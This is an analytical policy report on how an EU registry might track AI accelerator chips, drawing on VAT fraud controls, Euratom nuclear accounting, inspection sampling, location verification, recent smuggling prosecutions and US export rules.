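| Nobody registers the sale: the holder sells the servers privately and neither side reports | 160 chips still with the seller | A count at the seller's site |
| Nobody declares the export: a lorry takes the servers out of the EU as ordinary computers | 160 chips at the last reported site | A customs search, a count or a location check |

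The software would raise no alert in any of these cases. A receiver that disappeared without confirming would trigger an alert after five working days, so a careful fraudster would confirm before disappearing.

An unregistered sale is risky for a firm that intends to stay in business, because its next count will be 160 chips short and it will have to report a theft or claim that it scrapped them. But if a shell company's first stock report isn't due for a year, its directors can disappear before then. Euratom requires operators to describe a new installation at least 200 days before the first delivery, and a chip registry could similarly inspect a new site before a large consignment arrives. The wait would have to be much shorter than 200 days, since honest new companies would face it too.

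### How tax offices compare sales and purchases

A business that sells goods to a business in another member state charges no VAT. The buyer declares the tax in its own country and normally deducts the same amount in the same return, so it owes no net VAT on the purchase.

The seller reports these sales in a periodic statement, which gives each buyer's VAT number and the total value sold to it. Most sellers file monthly, though small ones may file quarterly. Tax offices share the statements through the VAT Information Exchange System (VIES). The buyer enters the total of its purchases from other member states in its VAT return, and some countries, including Poland, also require a list by supplier. An official can then compare the sales foreign firms reported under a buyer's VAT number with the purchases the buyer declared.

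The comparison comes late. If a Dutch distributor sells the 20 servers to a Polish company on 1 March 2027, the distributor has until 30 April to file its statement for March, so the Polish tax office may not see the sale for 60 days. Many differences between the two reports have innocent causes, such as a credit note or an invoice that the two firms booked in different months, and officials need more time to rule these out.

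### The missing trader

In missing-trader fraud, a company buys goods from another member state without VAT, sells them at home with VAT, and disappears without handing over the tax. The European Commission's *Optional reverse charge mechanism to stay in place until 2027* (2022) names this fraud as the main target of the special rule described below.

Suppose the Polish company pays the Dutch distributor EUR 5 million for the 20 servers. Two days later it sells them to a Polish wholesaler for EUR 4.8 million, below cost, and adds VAT at the Polish rate of 23%:

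4.8 million × 0.23 = 1.104 million

The wholesaler pays EUR 5.904 million, including EUR 1.104 million in VAT. After paying the distributor, the company has EUR 904,000 left, and it closes without paying the tax office. The wholesaler deducts the VAT it paid, so the Polish treasury loses EUR 1.104 million. The company can sell at a loss because its profit comes from the unpaid tax.

If the wholesaler then sells the servers back to the Netherlands, it charges no VAT and can reclaim the EUR 1.104 million in VAT it paid. The servers can then make the same trip again. This version is called carousel fraud. Ten rounds with the same 20 servers would cost Poland about EUR 11 million.

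The Polish company could even declare its purchase from the distributor correctly, so that the two cross-border reports match, and then commit the fraud by keeping the tax from the domestic sale. Faster matching helps mainly by drawing attention to a new company's sudden large purchases before the company has time to close. A chip registry would have the same problem with a buyer that truthfully confirms a delivery and then smuggles the chips out of the EU.

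Computer chips were among the first goods to attract this fraud on a large scale, because they are small, valuable and easy to resell. In the Optigen case (2006), British firms had bought computer chips and sold them to other member states, and said they did not know that another company in the chain had defaulted on its VAT. The EU Court of Justice ruled that an innocent trader could still deduct its VAT. Later that year, in Kittel, a case about a Belgian dealer in computer components, the Court ruled that a trader loses the deduction if it knew or should have known that it was taking part in fraud. The ruling gave honest wholesalers a reason to investigate suspiciously cheap suppliers. A similar rule would make a chip seller responsible for a sale to an obvious shell company, even if all the reports matched.

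The Commission estimates that carousel fraud costs public budgets between EUR 12.5 billion and EUR 32.8 billion a year, according to Europa Press' *Los Veintisiete pactan nuevas normas para reforzar la lucha contra el fraude*. The wide range suggests that undeclared tax is hard to measure. The estimate covers all goods and services, so it doesn't indicate how much of the loss involves chips.

### The special VAT rule for integrated circuits

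The standard defence is the reverse charge, which makes the buyer rather than the seller liable for VAT on certain domestic sales. The Polish company in the example would then collect no VAT from the wholesaler, so it would have none to steal. The UK, then an EU member, introduced a reverse charge for mobile phones and computer chips in 2007. Article 199a of the EU's VAT Directive now allows any member state to do the same for integrated circuits, "such as microprocessors and central processing units", before a manufacturer builds them into products for end users. Germany applies the rule to orders of EUR 5,000 or more.

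The VAT reverse charge may apply to a loose accelerator, but it probably does not apply to a finished server, because the chips are already inside it. Card-mounted accelerators are harder to classify, and their treatment may depend on the country. Monda and Megne (2026) report in *The implementation and impact of the VAT reverse charge mechanism* that definitions, thresholds and procedures vary across the EU.

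As of early December 2026 the rule still applies, but it expires on 31 December unless the Council extends it. On 1 October the Commission proposed extending it to 30 June 2030, according to Sigmalive's *Κομισιόν* (2026). The Council does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the reverse charge works, though most of it is the opinion of the officials who run the scheme. Sigmalive reports that 24 member states told the Commission it had proved useful, and Monda and Megne found that tax authorities generally regard it as effective. Monda and Megne also warn that the rule may push fraud into other products, sectors or member states. Smugglers could respond to a chip registry in the same way, by moving to models just below its threshold or to a country with few inspectors.

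The reverse charge removes the profit from stealing VAT, but it does not record where the goods are. A smuggler who earns money by selling chips in a restricted country does not need to steal tax, so this defence would not work for the registry.

### Faster VAT reports from 2030

From 1 July 2030, businesses will report sales between member states digitally and in near real time, using electronic invoices in a common European format. According to Politis' *VAT in the Digital Age*, electronic invoicing will also become the default in the EU. A seller will generally have ten days after the sale to issue the invoice, and the buyer will generally report within five days of receiving it. The Polish tax office would therefore learn of the 1 March sale by about mid-March instead of the end of April.

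The invoice will describe the goods and give the quantity, but it need not include serial numbers. An official could see that a company with no premises had bought 20 AI servers, which would be a useful warning, but could not tell which servers. If the invoice also included the registry's transfer reference, an official could use either record to find the other.

In July 2026 EU finance ministers also gave the European Public Prosecutor's Office and OLAF direct access to VAT data in Eurofisc, the network national tax officials use to share information on suspicious trade. The change is meant to speed up investigations, according to Europa Press. OLAF would need equivalent access to a chip registry, because a single shell company might leave traces in both the registry and the VAT data.

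### Smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026

Most public smuggling cases involve chips that US law forbids sending to China without a licence. They show several of the methods in the table above, but most of the claims below are accusations that courts have not yet tested.

A Californian case from August 2025 involved a receiver that did not exist. US prosecutors charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a small firm that had named a customer in Singapore for an order worth more than $28 million. According to the complaint, a US export control officer could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and found no such company at the address. The documents were consistent with each other, so someone had to visit the address to find this out.

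False paperwork also appears in the case of Greg Lui, whom US authorities arrested on 1 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that prosecutors accuse him of sending servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One order was for 27 servers with H100 accelerators at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 accelerators at eight per server.

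The largest case concerns people linked to the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, describes sales of about $2.5 billion of servers to a Bangkok company and the use of dummy servers with genuine stickers. An inspector who read only the labels would have concluded that every server was in place. This is the clearest reason for a registry to rely on a chip's built-in identity rather than its printed number.

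False labels can also disguise real chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a Texas case over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators, in which workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports relabelled goods, apparently legitimate companies and transit points in Southeast Asia across five prosecutions.

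Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 74 servers that had gone to China. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), 50 of the servers went through Indonesia, eight through Japan and 16 directly. Border officials seized another 56, or 43% of the 130 servers in the case. That share is a poor estimate of how much smuggling officials stop in general, because nobody can count the shipments they miss.

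The accused in Taiwan include two Super Micro employees and one from Nvidia, so a registry could not assume that a well-known maker's reports were truthful. Sending such servers to China is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied on charges such as breach of trust and forging documents. An EU state in a similar position could prosecute under a law against false registry reports, even if it had trouble proving that the export was illegal.

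No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve AI accelerators diverted through an EU company. This is weak evidence that such diversion does not happen. With no record of chip movements inside the EU, authorities would have trouble noticing a diversion, and smugglers have had convenient routes through Southeast Asia. EU firms have diverted less advanced electronics. In 2023, a Dutch court jailed a businessman for sending chips and other components to Russia. EconoTimes reports that the US Commerce Department plans to require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for some American companies. If that closes the usual routes, some of the trade may move to Europe, much as VAT fraud moves when one country tightens its rules.

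### Counting a sample

A physical count does not depend on either company's report, but checking every accelerator at a large site takes a long time. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, so they check a random sample large enough to make finding at least one fault very likely.

Suppose a site has N chips on its books, d of them are missing, and the inspector checks n. Any one missing chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is then approximately:

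(1 − n/N)^d

The inspector sets this equal to β, the risk of failure that the registry will accept, and solves for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, β is 0.05. At a site with 10,000 chips, the number of checks depends heavily on how many are missing:

| Chips missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 30 |
| 100 | about 295 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
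| 1 | 9,500 |

At two minutes per check, 295 checks take about ten hours, which two people can do in a day, and the 2,590 checks take about 86 hours. The registry would have to decide how small a theft it wanted to catch. If it chose 16 H100s, the reporting threshold discussed earlier, the inspector would need about 1,710 checks at this site.

The sample needed to detect a fixed number of missing chips grows with the size of the site. Finding at least one of 100 missing chips at a Gigafactory with 100,000 takes about 2,950 checks. If the missing share is fixed instead, the sample hardly grows. When 1% of chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough whatever the site's size. Large operators could therefore lose more chips than small ones before a sample of the same size was likely to reveal the loss.

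The number of servers an inspector must check also depends on how the chips go missing. Ten thousand accelerators fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. If a thief takes one chip from each of 100 servers, the inspector needs to open about 37 servers and check everything inside. If the thief takes 12 complete servers, with 96 chips, the inspector has to look for about 277 of the listed servers, though confirming that a server is in its rack takes less work than opening it.

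The formula assumes that a check always spots a missing item, which is wrong if the dummies are good. If an inspector recognised a dummy only half the time, the sample for 100 missing chips would have to double to about 590. Reading the chip's built-in identity is a better solution, since a sticker cannot supply the chip's secret key.

The inspector also has to choose the sample without warning and check it before anyone can bring in chips from elsewhere. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the "periodic" audits in the US bill described below because a dishonest company could move incriminating equipment before auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this practical point also applies to an EU registry. Two sites of the same group could lend each other servers if they were inspected on different days, so inspectors should sometimes visit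 both at once.

### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification would let an authority check a chip's location remotely. A computer at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with the secret key that confirms its identity and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the reply took. The number is different each time, so the holder cannot replay an old answer.

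The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark in Warsaw gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Warsaw. It could be in Vilnius or, outside the EU, in Minsk. It can't be in Beijing, because a reply from nearly 7,000 km away would take almost 70 milliseconds. Even a reply in 2 milliseconds only places the chip within 200 km, an area that includes the Belarusian city of Brest.

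A slow reply proves much less, because the signal may have taken a detour or waited in a busy network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining several landmarks to narrow the area, and asking internet providers for details of their networks as a supplementary check. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply also helps, because congestion varies but distance does not.

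The main weakness of signal delay for a registry inside the EU is its precision. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts the usual precision at the level of a country, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it relatively low. That is useful for telling Germany from China, but many EU borders are a few dozen kilometres from a big city, and there a delay of one millisecond can cover two or three member states. Signal delay could therefore help show that a chip was still in or near the EU, but it would seldom prove which member state it was in, so the registry would still need transfer reports and inspections.

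Cheating is hard without the chip's key, because relaying the signal to a chip in China only lengthens the delay. But a smuggler who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near Warsaw and answer from there while the real chip ran in Shanghai. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) instead looks at recognising an individual processor from its own characteristics, which might be useful for older chips whose keys are missing or poorly protected.

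The technology has moved from proposals to early products since 2025. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version, which measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. In December 2025 Nvidia presented this as optional software that customers would install themselves. Chip makers could add the function to chips already in use by updating their firmware, the chips' built-in software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) was more cautious about timing, rating the feasibility as high but expecting the work to take two to four years. It also doubted that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware was strong enough, so some governments might insist on new chips.

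No landmark can reach a chip that is switched off, in a sealed box or in a data centre without an outside connection. A missing reply is normal in these cases, so the registry would have to rely on a visit. Stolen chips that a smuggler kept offline would not reply either, but the registry could at least list chips that had not replied for longer than expected from their owners' reports.

### The Chip Security Act

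The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory for chips exported from the United States. The version the House committee approved, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to give reliable evidence of whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

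The committee text would let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, inventories and location signals, rather than requiring signal delay. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations as an option. If the department settled for attestations, the law would create another set of reports, with the weaknesses already described.

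By November 2026 the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence budget law, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to put the bill in the final package with few changes. Congress had not yet passed the package at the time of that report, but it has passed a defence budget law every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

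The law would not give the EU a registry. Its purpose would be to find chips that had reached prohibited countries, and a legal move from Rotterdam to Warsaw would matter little for that. The location data would go to American authorities or companies, so an EU body would need an agreement to see it.

### Resistance from vendors and users

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

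Foster has an interest in the bill's success and the association in its failure, so the prototype and Nvidia's own development work are better evidence. They support Foster's claim that the basic method is possible, but a test on willing customers' machines can't show whether it would work reliably on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

Regular signals also raise privacy objections, because whoever runs the landmarks would learn roughly where a company keeps its chips and when they are online. If Nvidia runs them, European cloud companies would be giving this information to a foreign supplier, and their governments might not accept that for sensitive sites. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions and backdoors (hidden means of access) in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. European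 buyers could reasonably ask for independent tests before installing the software.

Some of the privacy loss is avoidable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures its own distance and then signs only a statement that it is in a permitted area. The chip could also deliberately delay its replies so that their timing revealed only that it was inside the region. For an EU registry, the statement could be "inside the EU", and the precise address would stay in national files. However, the chip would need a secure processor that its owner could not alter, and current accelerators may not have one good enough. Until they do, an authority would have to either see more than it needs or trust the owner's software.

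## How a supplier country's conditions follow goods inside the EU

A signed statement that a chip is "inside the EU" would satisfy a supplier country that treats the EU as a single destination, but it would be little use to one that lets chips into the Netherlands freely and limits how many go to Poland. The United States has treated the EU as one destination for nuclear material for three decades. In January 2025 it tried to rank the member states separately for AI accelerators, which would have required far more detailed records.

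### Codes that travel with uranium

Countries that export uranium usually attach conditions, such as a ban on using it in weapons or passing it to certain countries. Euratom accepts these conditions in cooperation agreements, and the Euratom Treaty makes the European Commission responsible for checking that operators in the member states follow them. The Commission issues obligation codes, which operators attach to the material in their accounts.

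Article 19 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation requires the code in monthly reports, yearly stock lists, advance notices and the operator's records. If the 40 fuel assemblies from the German factory contained American uranium, the factory would enter the US code on its shipment lines, and the Spanish power station would enter it on its receipts. Years later, the station could tell from its records that an American condition applied, even if it had never dealt with an American company.

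Operators may mix uranium with different codes unless an agreement forbids it. Nobody can then separate the American atoms from the Canadian ones, so the regulation applies a principle of proportionality: whatever leaves the mixture carries the codes in the same proportions as the mixture itself. Suppose a factory blends 600 kg of uranium under a US code with 400 kg under a Canadian code, both enriched to 4%, and sends 250 kg to Spain. The American share of the shipment is:

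250 × 600 / 1,000 = 150 kg

The other 100 kg carries the Canadian code. The factory keeps 450 kg under the US code and 300 kg under the Canadian one.

Without this rule, a factory could escape a condition by mixing. If the 400 kg had carried no code, the factory might claim that all 250 kg came from that unrestricted part and export it without asking anyone. Under the proportionality rule, 150 kg of the shipment stays subject to the American conditions.

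Article 20 lets the Commission approve simpler arrangements where they suit a plant's work. An operator that handles many deliveries from different suppliers can ask to run a pool. Its ordinary reports then show a single pool code for all the material, and a separate monthly report gives the total for each supplier. The Commission decides case by case and can withdraw its permission.

Operators can also ask to exchange codes. Suppose the German factory has 200 kg of uranium enriched to 4% under the US code, and a Swedish factory has the same amount and quality without a code. After an exchange, the Swedish uranium carries the US code and the German uranium carries none, although neither lot has moved. The German factory could then sell its uranium in a country that the US conditions would have ruled out. The United States still has 200 kg of enriched uranium in the EU under its conditions,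 which is all that its agreement was meant to secure. The two quantities must be equivalent under the agreement concerned, so 200 kg of natural uranium would presumably not qualify, and the Commission may set conditions of its own.

### The US–Euratom agreement

The United States and Euratom signed their current agreement in November 1995, and the Official Journal of the European Communities published it as *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). They are its only parties, and it defines "Community" to include all the territories where the Euratom Treaty applies. American material comes under the agreement when it enters those territories, after written notice from the United States. It stays covered until it leaves or becomes unusable or practically irrecoverable.

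Sending the 40 assemblies from Germany to Spain therefore requires nothing from the United States, and the operators repeat the code in their reports. A shipment to France needs the usual advance notice to the Commission, but not American consent. Article 10 also bars both parties from using the agreement to impede the free movement of nuclear material and equipment within the Community. The main restriction inside the EU is Article 7, which rules out any military use, so a French operator could not move American uranium into the country's defence programme.

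Conditions on destination apply when material leaves the Community. For low-enriched fuel like the 40 assemblies, each side gives the other a list of countries to which it may send the fuel on. To stay on the American list, a country must have made effective non-proliferation commitments and have its own nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Spent fuel and plutonium have separate lists with stricter criteria. The United States considers unlisted destinations case by case.

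Whether a shipment counts as internal depends on where the Community's outer boundary runs, and Brexit moved that boundary. The United Kingdom was a member state in 1995, and the agreement's annex lists British plants at Sellafield and Dounreay among the Community's own facilities. A shipment of American uranium from Germany to Britain was then an internal transfer. Since Brexit, the same shipment has been a transfer to a third country.

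The United States had separate nuclear agreements with Austria, Spain, Portugal, Sweden and Finland. The 1995 agreement ended all five, and it replaces the supply terms of any American agreement with a country that joins the Community later. Its preamble cites free movement within the Community as a reason for common conditions. Five sets of national terms would have been awkward to apply to uranium that could move freely between the countries.

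The member states share responsibility in return. If one of them commits a serious violation, the United States may suspend cooperation with the whole Community after holding consultations and allowing time to correct the fault. Each government therefore has a reason to care how well the other member states control their material, even though the United States does not ask which of them holds it.

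The agreement's first 30 years ended in 2026. It continues in five-year periods unless either side gives six months' notice, and the conditions on peaceful use and on transfers to third countries would still apply if it were terminated.

### Rotterdam to Warsaw under US chip law

The US Export Administration Regulations define a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and for chips they treat the EU as 27 separate countries rather than a single territory. When the Dutch distributor sends 60 servers from Rotterdam to Warsaw, it is re-exporting them. If the Polish buyer sold them to another company in Kraków, the sale would be an in-country transfer. American rules can apply to both transactions, even though Nvidia's accelerators are made in Taiwan, because the rules also cover certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

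A re-export needs a licence only if a rule requires one for the destination, the user or the use. US law has therefore long been able to treat a chip in Rotterdam differently from the same chip in Warsaw, even when no rule did so. Europeans had little reason to notice this until January 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule required a licence for advanced accelerators almost everywhere in the world but exempted 18 close partners. Ten of these were EU member states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 member states, including Poland, Czechia, Austria, Portugal and Greece, faced limits.

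Between 2025 and 2027, a country subject to the national limit could receive computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s, not counting chips supplied under special authorisations. One planned AI Gigafactory, with at least 100,000 processors, would have needed at least twice that. Small orders, totalling up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not need a licence or count towards the national limit. The sale of 60 servers with 480 accelerators to Warsaw would have fallen within this small-order allowance, but four such sales to the same buyer in a year would have exceeded it.

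Large companies from the favoured countries could apply for authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. Authorised companies could keep no more than 7% of their total computing power in any one limited country. Suppose an Irish cloud company with 100,000 H100s had 6,500 of them in Warsaw. Moving another 1,000 there from Dublin would raise its Polish share from 6.5% to 7.5% and break the condition. Its EU total would not change, and neither the Irish nor the Polish customs authority would have a record of the move.

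The Commission objected on the day the Biden administration announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the single market. Under it, a cloud company in Munich could have bought as many accelerators as it liked, while a competitor in Vienna would have faced a limit. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* says that the unequal treatment surprised many people, and that the Polish government tried to find out why Poland was in the second group.

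A supplier might reasonably trust some EU states more than others, because each licenses its own exports and their authorities differ in staff and experience. But the ranking would have been hard to enforce where it mattered most, on transfers between those states. A Polish firm could have ordered servers through a Dutch affiliate and had them brought over by lorry, and Washington would have found out only if the affiliate reported it.

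Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before the first deadline, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, however, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty over which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026.

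### US licensing in December 2026

The November rule replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones. Before it, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced accelerators needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for companies with headquarters in China or certain other states wherever they operated. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. No EU member state is on the list, so the Rotterdam distributor can normally re-export its servers to Warsaw without a licence. It would need one in these cases:

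- The Polish buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The distributor knows that the servers will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to such companies.

The second condition is new, and it uses the same performance score that gives an H100 15,824 points. The limit is 12 million points for a data centre or a linked group of them:

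12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

If the Warsaw data centre's 8,380 accelerators were H100s, renting about 9% of them to Chinese companies would put it over the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked sites count together if they share resources and balance work between them. An operator that rented out 400 H100s at each of two such sites, in Warsaw and Prague, would therefore exceed the limit, although neither site would alone. A supplier that cannot get the customer information it asks for must assume the use is prohibited.

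Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement also covers a later change of use, even if the holder of the chips at that point had no part in the original sale. A Polish operator could buy its accelerators lawfully from the Dutch distributor and still need an American licence two years later to take on a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

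This rule treats Rotterdam and Warsaw the same, but a later one could treat them differently. BIS added the five new countries because it thought chips were likely to leak through them. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or sanctions on particular companies. If a smuggling route through one member state came to light, Washington could add that state to the list without adding the other 26.

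A small difference between member states may remain for chip design companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based outside certain US country groups cannot obtain the "authorized" status that makes it easier to have advanced chips manufactured. Cyprus and Malta have traditionally been outside those groups, and the other 25 member states inside them.

### Pax Silica

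Pax Silica is an American initiative, launched in December 2025, to build supply chains for AI and semiconductors among partner countries, which join by signing a declaration. Some EU member states saw it as a way to avoid another ranking, and others saw it as a way for Washington to influence European export controls.

The Commission needed a mandate from the member states to join Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact. In March 2026 their representatives failed to agree on one, and Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that France would have voted against it. France replied that seven other governments had taken the same position, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). They wanted more explanation and objected that the US would not negotiate its text. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France presented the initiative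 as an attempt to colonise Europe.

Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported the EU joining Pax Silica and thought it should present a united front, according to *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, a Euronews article reprinted by Newswav. The eastern states had the most to fear from another ranking, and Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that they asked for guarantees on the flow of chips. *EU splits on US-led initiative as new export control regime* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the main concern in April, three months after the last compliance date in the abandoned rule, was that new American controls could fragment the single market.

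The governments settled their differences once the Commission gave assurances about their role. Their ambassadors approved the mandate on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026), and a senior Commission official signed in Washington later that month. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined individually by the start of June, according to Euronews (2026), and Germany and the Netherlands signed at the same summit as the Commission. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists these five beside the EU, while the other 22 member states appear only through the EU's signature.

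The declaration is not legally binding and does not appear to guarantee anyone chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are both members, and on 15 November they were among ten countries that signed a further text on protecting sensitive technology, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The next day BIS released the rule that requires licences for shipments to Singapore. Holland & Knight reports that the rule also imposes a new requirement on the Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies. Neither the EU nor any member state signed the November text, perhaps only because the occasion was a retreat for founders.

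EU membership therefore gives the eastern states little protection against another ranking. The US–Euratom agreement gives much more, because the Community is a party to it and the agreement forbids using its terms to restrict movement within the Community. An agreement on chips would need a similar clause to have the same effect.

### What each kind of condition requires

A supplier's conditions largely determine which movements someone has to record:

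| Supplier's rule | Effect on a move between member states | Records it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| US–Euratom agreement | None, but the code goes with the material | The code at each holder, and checks at the external border |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Could use up a national or company limit | Stocks in each member state, updated after every move |
| November 2026 rule | Usually none | Who owns the operator and who rents its computing power |
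| Possible future listing of one member state | Licence needed to move chips there | Every move into that state |

Even a supplier that treats the EU as one destination benefits from some internal records, because the last holder before the external border has to know that a condition exists. For uranium, the code in each operator's accounts shows this. For chips, a customs officer could look up the serial number at the border and see the condition, even if earlier holders had not passed it on. The seller's notice under the Dual-Use Regulation is weaker, because it covers EU export controls and depends on each company keeping its papers.

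If a supplier country restricts some EU states more than others, it has to deal with the lack of records of chip transfers between them. It can trust companies to report their own transfers, demand that Europeans keep a registry, or restrict the favoured states too, since chips can leave those states by lorry. Restricting the favoured states would hurt the Netherlands and Germany most, which would give them more reason than Poland to want a registry, even though the original limits were on Poland.

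Recording American conditions on chips would also raise a question of authority that does not arise with uranium. Euratom agreed to its suppliers' conditions and received commitments in return, and its treaty obliges the Commission to ensure that operators observe those conditions. The United States imposes its chip rules on European companies through its own law. Governments that worried about Pax Silica might well refuse to pay for a registry that enforced those rules unless the United States promised something in exchange, such as equal treatment of all 27 member states.

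### Why chips cannot exchange conditions like uranium

Uranium of the same enrichment is interchangeable, so an American condition can attach to any 200 kg of it. A condition on an accelerator can stay with that particular chip, because each one has a serial number and advanced models also have a built-in key. Suppose a data centre has 600 accelerators under an American condition and 400 without one, and sells 250. The registry would use the serial numbers to identify which of the 250 were under the condition, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. Euratom's rule for the blended uranium would instead assign 150 of them to the United States.

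The US–Euratom agreement applies the principles of equivalence and proportionality to nuclear material, but not to equipment, which it defines mainly as complete reactors. Two reactors of the same design can still be told apart, and the conditions on each last until nobody can use it for nuclear purposes. An accelerator is much closer to a reactor than to uranium powder in this respect. American chip law is even stricter about mixing. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule still covers an American chip built into a foreign-made machine, however small a part of the machine it is.

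No physical barrier would stop two companies from swapping the conditions on two identical new H100s, but the supplier would have to agree. It would have little reason to, because a swap would make the chip it had licensed harder to trace. Two used chips may also differ in wear, remaining warranty, and whether their software supports location checks. Repair is the one useful exception. When a maker replaces a failed accelerator, the registry could move the condition to the new chip once the maker confirmed that it had received the old one.

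Like uranium, computing power is much more interchangeable than chips are. A customer that rents the equivalent of 700 H100s usually doesn't know or care which machines do the work, and an operator can move the job from Warsaw to Prague overnight. The November rule therefore limits total computing power across linked sites instead of listing chips. An authority could use a chip registry to confirm how much computing power an operator had at those sites, but it would need the operator's customer records to find out who used it.

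## What the IAEA concludes about EU member states

The United States has one nuclear agreement with Euratom and seldom needs to know which member state holds its uranium, but the IAEA does. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, each government without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. But by 1970 the European Commission was already keeping accounts of the member states' nuclear material, which they traded freely with one another.

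Belgium, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the NPT but delayed ratifying it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA (Sudakovova, *BREXATOM*, 2019). They signed one in April 1973, together with Denmark, Ireland and Euratom, and it took effect in 1977. Officials usually call it by its document number, INFCIRC/193 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany...*, 1973). States without nuclear weapons that became EU members later also joined the agreement, which now covers 26 states. France has a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA.

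### One agreement, four units

INFCIRC/193 does not settle on a single unit for its rules. Some apply to a site, some to a state, some to the group of states without nuclear weapons, and some to the whole Community, which includes France:

| Unit | What the agreement attaches to it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance area | Records, reports and the IAEA's technical conclusion | Articles 30, 56 and 63 |
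| Single state | The promise to accept safeguards; a possible demand from the IAEA's Board | Articles 1, 18 and 19 |
| The non-weapon states together | The line that makes a shipment an export; a shared exemption quota | Articles 12, 37, 92 and 98 |
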